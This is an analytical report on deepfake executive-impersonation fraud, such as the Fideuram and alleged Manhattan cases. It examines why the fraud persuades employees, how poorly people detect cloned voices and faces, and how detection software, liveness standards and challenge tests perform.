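| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |
| **Total** | **$31,943,796** |

These six account for about a quarter of the money. If the other victims lost similar amounts, there were roughly two dozen victims, so perhaps one in a hundred targeted companies paid, or fewer. The estimate is rough because prosecutors may have picked out the larger losses. But it suggests that the fraudsters could keep going even though almost every attempt failed, since a single success brought in millions.

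*Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) reports that the money allegedly went to accounts in at least nine countries, including Portugal, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The group then allegedly converted it to cryptocurrency and divided it. Prosecutors attribute much of the laundering to Hazan. According to the indictment, as reported in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026), he boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years. If the boast is true, which is far from certain, he had other customers, because the whole alleged scheme brought in less than a third of that amount.

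An employee of the New York investment bank believed the story and authorised a wire transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. According to Brinsa, the indictment does not explain why. The back office may have been doing a routine check on a new recipient, or one person may have thought the payment looked suspicious. About a month later, the Rhode Island bank lost $2.68 million to the same approach.

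### Why a secret deal explains so much

A large payment to an unknown company, at short notice and on the word of one superior, should worry anybody who handles money. In both cases the fraudsters told a story that made these features seem normal. In the story, the recipient is new because the company has never bought this business before, the payment is urgent because of the deal's timetable, and colleagues know nothing because the law restricts who may be told. At Fideuram, the fraudsters also cited the fear of a leak to explain why the payment would come from a subsidiary instead of the parent.

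Evidence should multiply the odds that a request is genuine by the probability of seeing that evidence if the request is genuine, divided by the probability of seeing it if the request is a fraud.

Suppose an employee thinks the odds are 100 to 1 that a payment to an ordinary supplier is genuine, then finds that a colleague who should know about it has never heard of it. If that happens with 10% of genuine supplier payments and 95% of fraudulent ones, the ratio is about 0.1, and the odds fall to roughly 10 to 1. The employee would probably stop and look into it. With a secret acquisition, the colleague would be ignorant in perhaps 90% of genuine cases too. The ratio is then about 0.95, and the odds barely move. (All of these percentages are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact values.)

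The secret deal gives each of the usual warning signs an innocent explanation, so they no longer help even a watchful employee detect the fraud.

The story that provides this protection is unlikely from the start. Very few genuine acquisitions begin with a WhatsApp message to a subsidiary's chairman from a number he doesn't know, or with an email asking someone in accounting to join a deal the same afternoon. An employee who asked how often such requests turn out to be real would have good reason to refuse before hearing any of the details. But people rarely ask that, and instead judge the story by whether it is coherent, which this one is.

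Molesini's seniority and experience made this lie more believable, though they might be expected to protect a target. As chairman of a bank in a large group, he could reasonably expect to hear about a secret acquisition, while an accounts clerk might encounter one once in a career, if ever. Il Post's remark that the sum was normal for such deals is therefore more relevant to him than it would be to a clerk.

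Neither set of fraudsters could use secrecy to rule out a call to the chief executive. An employee bound to confidentiality may not be free to tell a colleague about the deal, but can still ring the chief executive, who supposedly knows about it, on a number the company already holds. The script's prepared answer deals with telling a colleague. To prevent a call to the chief executive, the group allegedly relied on having already supplied one, so that the employee would feel no need to make another.

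### Why the second voice sounds like confirmation

Two people who agree are usually better evidence than one. If a chief executive and an outside lawyer whose firm has a reputation to protect describe the same deal, the listener naturally treats the lawyer as a second witness. Brinsa argues of the American case that a lawyer who already knows about the transaction can sound as if they are independently vouching for it.

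The same ratio shows why the employee is wrong to rely on the lawyer's call when the false chief executive supplied the lawyer. If a lawyer would confirm the details in 90% of genuine deals, and a lawyer picked at random would confirm an invented deal only 1% of the time, the call would multiply the odds that the deal is genuine by 90, and the employee could be almost certain. But fraudsters who invent a deal will produce a lawyer to confirm it practically every time, so the true ratio is about 0.9 and the call is no evidence that the deal is genuine.

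The order of contact helps to hide the fraud. In the American scheme the chief executive told the employee to contact the lawyer, a step that feels like checking. The documents then made the lawyer seem genuine, as the letter of authorisation had done for the false lawyer in 2020. At Fideuram the false lawyer himself supplied the power of attorney, which appeared to show that Intesa's management had approved the deal, and the headed paper, which appeared to show that a law firm was handling it.

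A lawyer is also useful for other reasons. It would be odd for a chief executive to discuss account numbers with a clerk, but lawyers do send closing instructions and ask for signatures. If the employee wants to consult someone, a legal reason not to, given by a lawyer, is more convincing than a plain order from the boss. The employee also probably doesn't know the lawyer well enough to notice that anything is wrong, although at Fideuram the fraudsters gave up that advantage by choosing a lawyer Molesini knew.

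The Fideuram fraud went beyond the usual pair of fake voices by deceiving two colleagues separately. Molesini heard from a fake chief executive and a fake lawyer, while the treasury head heard from a different fake chief executive and from Molesini himself. Each man could believe that the other had reached the same conclusion separately, which was true in a sense, since the fraudsters had sent them separate messages. Any rule that two people must approve a payment assumes that one of them may notice what the other has missed, but here the fraudsters had given both men a reason not to check.

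### What the AI contributed

The Fideuram fraud used a synthetic voice only in a phone call supposedly from a lawyer. The false Messina and the false chief executive who contacted the treasury head both wrote messages. A forger could have produced the confidentiality agreement, the power of attorney and the payment instructions twenty years ago.

It is somewhat uncertain whose voice was imitated and whether software produced it. Sky TG24, Il Post, il Giornale and Forbes Italia all report that the fraudsters cloned Nastasi's voice, but all four follow Corriere della Sera, so they amount to one source. Two of Reuters' own sources say the same. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Voce falsa dell'AD di Intesa con l'IA* (2026) reports instead that a cloned voice impersonated Messina. Nastasi, the lawyer, is much more likely given Reuters' sources, but neither Reuters nor Il Post explains how anyone established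 that software produced the voice. The main evidence is that Molesini recognised it, which a good human imitation could also explain.

If the reports are right, the cloned voice removed a reason for doubt that nothing else in the fraud could have removed as easily. Molesini had already accepted an unfamiliar number, and an unfamiliar voice claiming to be Nastasi would have given him a second reason to be suspicious. Hearing a voice he knew also made up for the weakness of the first contact, since he had not heard Messina speak.

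In the American case, the group allegedly used the clone at a different point. Employees may know their chief executive's voice from company meetings or recorded presentations, so the group imitated it. A clone is useful when the target remembers the real voice, but employees were unlikely to know a partner at a London law firm, so an ordinary voice would do for that role. Prosecutors describe the group as using AI to imitate lawyers as well as executives, but their account of Soall concerns a man with a handwritten script who needed to sound like a lawyer, not like any particular lawyer.

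The script also suggests that people operated these fakes. Somebody had to hear the employee's question, find the right passage and say it convincingly. A chatbot could do this now, but it would not need someone to write out the answers.

Older frauds used the same story without a cloned voice. Williams describes the case of a man sentenced in the United States in 2018 to 43 months in prison for his part in a ring that posed as executives and invented "secret" takeovers. The ring took over $1 million, before the first widely reported use of a cloned executive's voice. Il Giornale lists earlier frauds against Italian companies, including €5.5 million taken from the gambling company Sisal and €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, and regards the cloned voice as the difference between those cases and Fideuram. If so, the method could already bring in €18 million without voice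 cloning.

Fideuram is a bank with a great deal of cash, and its chairman could ask for sums that most companies could not pay, so the difference between €18 million and €95 million should not be attributed to AI. The stronger argument for AI's importance is that it lets fraudsters imitate many executives quickly. A human mimic may be able to imitate one chief executive after long practice. A group that approaches thousands of companies, as the Manhattan prosecutors allege, can write the lawyer's script, the confidentiality agreement and the story about a listed company once, but it needs a new voice whenever an employee agrees to a call, and may need it the same day. Cloning software can produce that voice from half a minute of a conference speech.

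## How well can people recognise a fake, and how often do these frauds fail?

An employee who takes a call from someone using an executive's cloned voice might notice that it does not quite match the executive's real voice, or that it does not sound human. Most people do poorly when researchers test them on these judgements, although the tests leave out much of what happens on a real call.

### Does a clone sound like the same person?

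In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial ElevenLabs product. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners did not know that some voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time.

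The listeners were much better at telling real people apart. The median listener accepted 100% of the pairs with one real person speaking twice, 83% of the pairs with a clone, and only 11% of the pairs with two real people who sounded similar. When an employee recognises a caller's voice, the odds that the caller is genuine should therefore rise by a factor of about 9 if the alternative is a human soundalike, but only 1.2 if it is a clone. A practised mimic would fool listeners more often than these soundalikes, whom the researchers picked from the same 220 speakers.

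In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger test, with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures taken from interviews and podcasts. Listeners accepted a clone as the same person in 59% of judgements, only ten points below the 69% for a second genuine recording of that person. They rejected some genuine recordings because people sound different from one occasion to the next.

Most of these listeners did not know the voices. In 78% of the judgements in *VIPBench*, the listener failed to pick the speaker's name from a short list. Someone who has worked for an executive for years should do better, but neither experiment measured how much better.

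### Can listeners tell cloned speech from natural speech?

Barrington and colleagues played 300 listeners one clip at a time and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices. They ran three experiments, each with 50 British listeners. In the first to use clones, listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. In another, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings and regenerated clones with obvious faults, so the listeners had fewer clues than usual.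 A fraudster can do the same with a recorded voice message but not on a live call.

Invented voices were easier to detect than voices cloned from real people. Listeners judged only 41% of the invented voices to be human in one experiment and 39% in another. The voices were made with software available in October 2024, so newer invented voices may be harder to detect. The clones sounded slightly more dominant than the real speakers, which would help someone posing as a boss.

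The largest of these listening tests is an online game described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Its 1,768 players judged clips from 138 speech systems and correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game. That average includes many older systems, and players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial ones. Between the two versions, accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. People seem to have become more suspicious of all recordings but no better at spotting fakes.

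This kind of suspicion would be hard to use at work. If one call in a thousand were fake, an employee with the players' accuracy would probably catch it, but would also wrongly suspect about 359 of the 999 genuine callers. In the game, half the clips were fake and the players knew to look for them. An employee who expects genuine calls will raise fewer false alarms but miss more fakes.

Practice helps a little. Players, who were shown the right answer each time, scored 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than fifteen. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not improve their answers. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people did better than chance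 with both faces and voices, but that detecting fakes is not a single general skill. A company therefore could not easily pick out a few gifted employees to screen its calls.

### Are people better with video?

People do somewhat better with video, at least when they watch recorded clips. The 195 participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly judged 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes. Their average confidence was almost the same for real videos (3.57) and deepfakes (3.56), so it did not indicate whether a video was real.

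In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed viewers silent clips of celebrities and recorded the viewers' brain activity and eye movements. Neither differed measurably between real videos and deepfakes. Viewers accepted 26.68% of the fakes as real overall, and 31.94% when the person was widely known. Perhaps viewers recognise a well-known face so quickly that they stop examining it.

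Viewers correctly identified human look-alikes 95.24% of the time. People are good at noticing when a face, like a voice, belongs to someone else, but a deepfake removes the differences they notice.

The table compares the main results. The last column is the second column divided by the third, and shows how much the odds that a voice or face is genuine should rise when someone accepts it as genuine.

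| Test | Genuine clips accepted | Fakes accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker? (Tang and Groh) | 69% | 59% | 1.2 |
| Human voice? (Barrington and colleagues) | 67% | 39% | 1.7 |
| Human voice? (Lavan and colleagues, third experiment) | 72% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Human voice? (Müller and Choong, commercial systems) | 64% | 39% | 1.7 |
| Real video? (*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*) | 79% | 28% | 2.8 |

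Even the best of these detection rates is weak grounds for approving a multimillion-dollar payment. The rate for video is also probably too high for current fakes, since researchers often use collections of deepfakes that are older than the software fraudsters now use.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments used a live call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) comes closest in subject. Its 22 listeners heard the openings of scam calls and did worse than chance, but the clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds and the listeners could not reply. The paper notes that real calls involve emotional and financial pressure, and persuasion that adapts to the victim.

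Most of these differences favour the fraudster. An employee who tells the chief executive that their voice sounds fake risks an embarrassing conversation, a risk that participants in an experiment don't face. Someone with an hour to send a payment will be thinking about the payment rather than the voice. In the scheme alleged in Manhattan, an email had already announced a confidential deal, so the employee expected a call and had no reason to wonder who was ringing. Poor picture quality also helps, because a flickering face on a compressed video call looks like a bad connection.

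In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), 47 participants received cues about how much to trust a recording, but the cues made no significant difference to their accuracy. This is weak evidence about the effect of an executive's rank, since the cues had no bearing on the participants' careers.

An employee on a live call has the advantage of being able to ask questions. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted speech and 76.7% for unscripted speech. The researchers suggest using open-ended questions to keep a caller talking. This advice is sensible but unproven, because neither effect remained statistically significant when they analysed length and scripting together. It may also work less well against voice conversion, in which a human operator supplies natural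 hesitations.

### Four attempts that failed

Failed attempts against four companies became public in 2024. Only one of the four fakes failed mainly because of how it sounded.

In October 2024, TechCrunch reported a failed attempt at Wiz, a cloud security company. Dozens of employees had received a voice message, apparently from the chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, that tried to obtain their login details. The fraudsters had trained the clone on a conference talk, but Rappaport is nervous about public speaking and sounds different on stage, and his employees knew his everyday voice. Public talks give fraudsters plenty of clean audio, but a clone trained on them copies how an executive addresses an audience. Contacting dozens of people was also a mistake, because any one of them could have warned the rest.

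At Ferrari, the impostor lacked private knowledge. Mashabane (2026), in *Deepfake attacks surge as criminals target trust, not systems*, relays a conference speaker's account that an executive asked the supposed chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, which book he had recommended the week before, and the call ended immediately. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the executive had first received WhatsApp messages about a big acquisition and a confidentiality agreement, from a number that was not Vigna's usual one and with an unfamiliar profile picture. On the call that followed, the voice had a convincing southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation. He was already suspicious when he asked about the book, and the question let him confirm his suspicion without judging the voice.

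The other two attempts failed because the request or the channel was odd. LastPass, which makes a password manager, reported in April 2024 that an employee had received WhatsApp calls, texts and at least one voicemail from someone using a cloned voice to impersonate its chief executive, Karim Toubba. The company didn't normally do business on WhatsApp and the messages were suspiciously urgent, so the employee ignored them and told the security team, without having to decide whether the voice was Toubba's.

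The failed attempt at WPP, the advertising group, was more elaborate. According to The Guardian in May 2024, fraudsters set up a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of WPP's agencies. In the meeting, they used a voice clone and YouTube footage to impersonate another senior executive, and posed as Read off camera in the chat window. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, hoping to obtain money and personal details. Read credited his staff's vigilance for the fraud's failure. The Guardian doesn't say exactly what made the agency head suspicious, but Read warned colleagues about requests for passports, money transfers and secret acquisitions, with little about how a fake looks or sounds.

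Flaws in the fake are the least dependable of the three causes, because better software removes them. Private knowledge stays useful for longer, but it fails if the fraudsters have read the executive's e-mail and found the book mentioned there. An odd request or channel should remain a useful clue as long as the fraudsters need an unusual payment and don't control the executive's real accounts. Such clues can also alert people who haven't heard the voice, which may be how the New York investment bank's back office stopped a colleague's wire.

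### How common is the fraud?

There is no reliable official count of frauds that use deepfaked executives. The FBI's report for 2025 includes 22,364 complaints labelled "AI related", with losses of $893 million. The FBI applies that label to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence, so its figures do not separate out deepfakes. Investment scams account for $632 million of the losses, or 71%, and business email compromise for just over 3%.

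The 135 complaints of business email compromise that mention AI had an average loss of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all complaints of that type. Fraudsters may save deepfakes for larger payments. Companies may also investigate more carefully after a large loss, which would make them more likely to discover that AI was involved.

The $30.3 million total for those 135 complaints is almost certainly too low. Prosecutors in Manhattan allege that one group took about $129 million in 20 months, or roughly $77 million a year, which is more than twice the FBI's figure for the entire category. Some of the group's victims were abroad and may never have complained to the FBI, but the five American victims described by type in the indictment together account for over $20 million.

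Hong Kong's Secretary for Security counted deepfakes separately from other fraud in a June 2024 reply, but only two of the three cases involved a fake finance chief. A count like this includes only victims who went to the police and realised what had deceived them.

The figure for Singapore is much higher and harder to interpret. *A real time warning system for fake videoconferences*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, cites Singapore's Cyber Security Agency for a count of over 1,200 cases in a passage on video fraud in the first quarter of 2026. Its example is a finance chief who sent about $500,000 in 2025 after a Zoom call with AI-generated colleagues. The authorities later recovered the money. If all 1,200 cases were that large, the losses would be $600 million in three months. Singapore's police put losses from scams of every kind at about S$1.1 billion (roughly $820 million)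 in all of 2024. Most of the cases must therefore be far smaller, and "video fraud" could include calls in which a human impostor simply wore a uniform.

Industry figures are less reliable. According to Mashabane, the speaker who described the Ferrari attempt also said that deepfake losses in Latin America alone could reach nearly $40 billion by 2027. The figure probably comes from a 2024 Deloitte forecast about bank fraud, which projected that generative AI would help increase fraud losses in the United States from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. That forecast covers fraud in general, not just deepfakes. Its starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2023, and nearly fourteen times the losses in complaints mentioning AI two years later.

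The speaker's claim that 62% of organisations had faced a deepfake attack in the past year has a better basis. It matches a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that the research firm Gartner published in September 2025. But the figure measures something else, because Gartner counted attacks whether or not they succeeded and included attacks on automated systems as well as employees.

### Why the published cases mislead

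The known cases understate how many companies have paid, because a company that loses money this way has good reasons to keep quiet. The 2019 fraud became public through an insurer that would not identify its client, and Fideuram's loss stayed out of the press for seven months. If a company recovers its money quickly, or loses too little to mention in its accounts, the fraud may never become public.

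Reported cases give a poor idea of how often the fraud works, because failures usually go unrecorded. An employee who ignores a strange voicemail has no loss to report. LastPass and Wiz sell security, so they can benefit from stories about alert staff, but most companies have less to gain from telling them. In the alleged American scheme, perhaps one targeted company in a hundred paid, but most of the failures probably ended with an unanswered e-mail, before anyone heard a cloned voice. Nobody has published how many employees pay once they are on the call, which is the most important figure here.

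Blaming a perfect deepfake can also make an employee who skipped a required check seem less careless, along with the company that let them skip it. Security firms sell products against deepfakes, so they have little reason to question such claims. These incentives don't show that any particular victim made up the deepfake, and cloning is cheap enough that most such claims are believable. But even in the 2019, Arup and Fideuram frauds, the published evidence for a deepfake comes mainly from the victims and later investigators.

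## Can detection software or a liveness check expose the fake?

People miss many deepfakes, so a company might use software to look for them. A passive detector analyses the sound or picture of a call without asking the caller to do anything. A liveness check tests whether the camera or microphone is receiving a real person who is present at that moment, often by asking for an action or response. The best recent systems of both kinds do well in laboratory tests, but they make enough mistakes that if a company tested every call, most of the callers it stopped would be genuine. A caller who passes may still have no right to ask for the money.

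### How a passive detector works

Developers train a passive detector on many recordings labelled real or fake until it can tell them apart. In video, useful signs of a fake include a seam around the swapped face or an unnatural skin texture, and some detectors measure the faint changes that blood flow causes in the skin. In audio, the signs are often too brief or faint for a listener to notice. The detector scores each new recording, and a higher score means the recording is more likely to be fake.

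Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on the score at which the detector raises an alarm. A company has to choose that threshold itself, and a lower one catches more fakes but also raises more false alarms.

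### Why new fakes get through

A detector learns to spot the faults left by the programs that made its training examples. Newer programs leave different faults, which the detector may miss.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested published detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, much of it on social media. The video detector GenConViT fell from an AUC of 0.96 on older test data to 0.63. The audio detector AASIST fell from 1.00 to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. The paper reports an average fall of 48% for audio and 50% for video, though its results for the three video detectors work out at about 41%.

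Commercial detectors did better. The best video detector classified 78% of videos correctly, and the best audio detector classified 89% of audio clips correctly. None of the 22 commercial models reached 90%, which the researchers considered a low estimate of trained human analysts' accuracy. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the researchers could not tell from a clip's source whether it was real, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors had classified it as fake.

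Retraining recovered much of the lost performance. After the researchers trained the published detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, the best reached 75% for video and 86% for audio, close to the commercial products. Much of what a company pays for in a commercial detector may therefore be recent training data, which goes out of date. Even after retraining, the audio detectors were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English and about 18% less accurate on clips with background music.

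The gap has not closed since. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites later audits of commercial tools and public detection platforms with similar results. But these studies mostly concern clips posted online, whereas an employee dealing with someone impersonating the finance chief is on a call.

### What a call does to the evidence

A call destroys some of the traces that a detector needs. Before sending a voice, a service such as Zoom suppresses background noise, cancels echo and compresses the sound, and the network may then lose part of the audio. The processing keeps the words clear but removes fine acoustic detail, where many signs of synthesis appear.

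In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured how much call services impair detection. They played genuine and synthetic speech through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded what arrived at the other end. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector's threshold is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%.

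Detectors trained on eight older public collections had error rates between 34% and 50%, so some were no better than guessing. A detector trained on untransmitted speech from the researchers' own collection had an error rate of 5.4% on similar speech. The rate rose to an average of 13.8% after the speech was sent through services such as Zoom and Telegram. It was only 6.8% for Zoom but 19.1% for Telegram.

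The researchers then trained a detector on paired recordings of the same utterance before and after transmission. The training taught it to represent each phoneme (a basic unit of speech sound) the same way in both. This reduced the error rate to 5.8% over all the test speech. The rate was 3.8% on Zoom, which was included in the training, and 10.2% on VooV, which was not. Echoes or noises such as rain and footsteps raised it to between 9% and 13%. A detector built for calls can evidently work if someone has trained it on the service the company uses.

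Poor image quality causes similar trouble. Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, report on a competition to detect altered faces in blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged images. It attracted 337 participants, and the winning entry had an AUC of 0.917 on a private test set that no team had seen. The third-place entry scored 0.923 on the public test, slightly better than the winner, but 0.869 on the private one, which added another kind of fake and two more kinds of damage. The competition used still images, and the thousands of frames in a video call should make detection easier, but Hopf and colleagues point out that fraudsters can degrade a picture deliberately.

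### Tracking the caller's eyes

Compression does less damage to evidence about how a caller behaves. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* describes a detector that estimates where on the screen the caller is looking. People look at the other person's face more when listening than when speaking. Software on the employee's side has the video the caller is watching, so it can compare the caller's gaze with the position of the employee's face and whose turn it is to talk.

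The researchers recorded 47 volunteers in conversations of about 11 minutes, then used two programs to swap the volunteers' faces in the recordings. Given about a minute of video, the detector was right 82% of the time. When the researchers trained and tested it on each program separately, it was right 99% of the time with FaceShifter, which works from a single photograph, but only 73% with DeepFaceLive, which uses a model trained on thousands of images.

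That difference is a bad sign for the method. The operator of a human-driven fake is a real person who looks at the screen normally, so the detector mostly picks up how badly the software copies the operator's eyes. It will probably become less effective as face swaps improve. It also makes mistakes about genuine people. Slight glare on glasses produced wildly wrong estimates, and the paper warns that the detector could misjudge people with a squint or unusual habits of eye contact.

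### Presentation attacks, injection attacks and their standards

Liveness checks are common in remote identity verification, for example when a bank opens an account for someone it has never met. In a presentation attack, fraudsters put something physical in front of the camera to deceive it, such as a photo, a screen or a mask. An injection attack replaces the signal from the camera or microphone, for example with a live face swap or a recording played into a call.

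A liveness check may be excellent at detecting masks and still accept an injected video, because the video has no paper edge or screen reflection to detect. Injection is also easier to repeat. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports experts' warning that a fraudster who can push false data into a system once can keep doing so in volume, whereas presentation attacks are generally slow and manual.

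The main international test standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only presentation attacks, which are attacks made at the capture device (ISO/IEC, 2023). A vendor can therefore pass without being tested against injected deepfakes.

The first specification for detecting injection attacks came from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). Its *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), numbered CEN/TS 18099, covers injection and leaves photos and masks to the ISO/IEC standard. Biometric Update calls it the only specification for injection attacks now in operation. An international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on it, but ISO/IEC lists it as a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article about a testing laboratory, gives 2027 as the planned year of publication. The laboratory already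 offers tests under the European specification at several levels, based on how much time and expertise an attack takes.

Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that "qualified trust service providers" must complete tests against both kinds of attack by the end of 2026. These companies issue legally recognised electronic signatures and certificates in the European Union.

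An ordinary video meeting has no such check. The standards apply to systems that verify identity, and nothing in the published accounts of the Arup or Fideuram frauds suggests that the victims' calls passed through one. A camera could cryptographically sign its video, which would help software at the other end recognise a substitute. According to Biometric Update, experts think this is technically possible but unlikely to become compulsory soon.

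### How a challenge works

A challenge is an unpredictable task or question given to a caller to expose a fake. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed the idea for live deepfakes, modelled on the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The task should be easy for a person and very hard for the deepfake software to imitate. *GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) developed the idea for video calls and tested it. It defines a challenge as a task that a caller can do during a live call, that degrades a deepfake, and that has details the tester can set at random.

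A test might begin with software choosing a head turn, 45 degrees to the left and 30 degrees down. The caller sees the instruction, perhaps acted out by an animated figure, and has a few seconds to follow it. The software measures the angle of the head to confirm that the caller has complied, and a passive detector or a human viewer checks the picture for faults during the movement. The software then repeats the process with other actions and combines the results.

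Checking that a caller moves as asked exposes a recording but not a live face swap, because the operator of a swap can turn their own head and the software copies the turn. Firc and colleagues note that researchers have shown commercial liveness services to be vulnerable for this reason. Movement can still help against a live swap by distorting the picture. Face-swap software learns mostly from faces that look towards the camera, so it has less training data for a head at a steep angle. A hand across the face is also difficult because the software must work out which parts of the picture are hand and which are face.

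In *GOTCHA*, 47 people performed eight challenges, and the researchers made deepfakes from the recordings. Human viewers distinguished the fakes from the originals with an AUC of 0.886, compared with 0.801 for an automatic score. The damage to the fakes was visible, unlike many signs that passive detectors use, so a person could see why a caller had failed.

The random choice matters because fraudsters can prepare for a fixed routine. In June 2026 India's national cyber crime centre warned that fraudsters were luring people into video calls and recording them as they blinked, spoke and turned their heads. The fraudsters then used the recordings to build fakes that could defeat liveness checks, according to The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026).

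### The Brno study

Face-swap software has become easier to use since *GOTCHA* was published. According to Mittal and colleagues, a convincing swap typically needed about 4,000 varied images of the target and up to a week of training. In October 2026, Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic published a test against two tools that need much less preparation. They gave FaceFusion four photographs of each person to be impersonated, and for DeepFaceLive they downloaded models that its users had already trained.

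Six volunteers recorded 108 live sessions. Each appeared six times as themselves and six times with each of the two face-swapping tools. The researchers chose 24 identities to impersonate and matched them to the volunteers by gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either tends to spoil a swap. Every session began with two seconds of stillness, followed by five to nine actions in random order. The volunteers turned or leaned their heads, changed expression, covered part of the face with a hand, or combined two of these actions. The passive detector had not been trained on either tool.

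The detector separated fake sessions from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.878 while the volunteers held still, and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over the random actions. In a hundred random pairs of one fake and one genuine session, it would rate the genuine session as more likely to be fake in about 12 pairs in the first case and about one in the second.

Some of this improvement may come from having more video. The still segment lasted two seconds, and the researchers compared it with an average over at least five actions, so a longer still segment might also have beaten 0.878. Single types of action improved on stillness much less, and not in every case.

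| Action | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions together | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Only one of the eight comparisons with stillness shows a difference large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The detector did worse against FaceFusion when volunteers covered part of the face than when they did nothing. The researchers had switched on a FaceFusion feature that handles objects in front of the face, which probably explains the result, but they did not repeat the test with it off. The difference could still be a fluke, since making eight comparisons raises the chance of finding one. Even so, it is a good reason to test challenges against current software before relying on them.

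Covering the face slowed the fakes down. Over all actions, volunteers took a median of 3.1 seconds to perform an action the software accepted in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. Response time alone separated fake from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.732, and it worked best on the covering gestures, at 0.800. A fake that shows no visible fault during a challenge may still respond suspiciously late. A genuine caller on a slow connection would too, so a company would have to measure normal response times on its own system. The researchers also left out sessions that timed out and kept no count of them.

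The complete system, which combined several detectors with the time limits, accepted 2 of 72 fake sessions (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine ones (a BPCER of 11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rates could easily be anywhere from about 0.3% to 10% for accepted fakes and from 3% to 26% for rejected genuine callers. Even those ranges are too narrow, because they treat the sessions as independent when all of them came from the same six people, who also belonged to one broad ethnic group.

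### Challenges for voice calls

On a phone call, the listener can ask the caller to make an unusual sound. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) described an early system of this kind. In *PITCH* (2024), Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues tested 20 such challenges with 100 participants. Whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth and talking while a recording played were among the most effective. The automatic detector was close to guessing on ordinary speech, with an AUC of 0.560, but reached 0.887 with the challenges.

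On a harder selection of the recordings, people alone judged 72.6% correctly and the software alone judged 87.7% correctly. When people had the software's advice, and the software decided whenever they were unsure, accuracy was 84.5%, slightly lower than the software alone. Correct advice fixed 45% of people's errors, but wrong advice led them into a mistake 30% of the time.

Voice challenges also go out of date. A newer voice converter defeated six of the nine challenges in the 2023 system about a year after the system was published.

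Mittal and colleagues designed their system mainly for the call centres of banks, insurers and government agencies, which receive millions of calls from people they do not know. They accept that simple precautions, such as calling back or asking a personal question, are often enough in an individual case. A finance employee who hears from the chief executive can usually call back, because the company already has the executive's number.

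### Which calls are worth testing?

Suppose a company runs a challenge test with the Brno system's error rates on 10,000 video calls, one of which is fake. The test would have a 97.2% chance of catching the fake, but it would also flag 11.1% of the other 9,999 callers, or about 1,110 genuine people. With that many false alarms, employees would soon learn to ignore them.

The same test is more useful when fakes make up a larger share of the calls.

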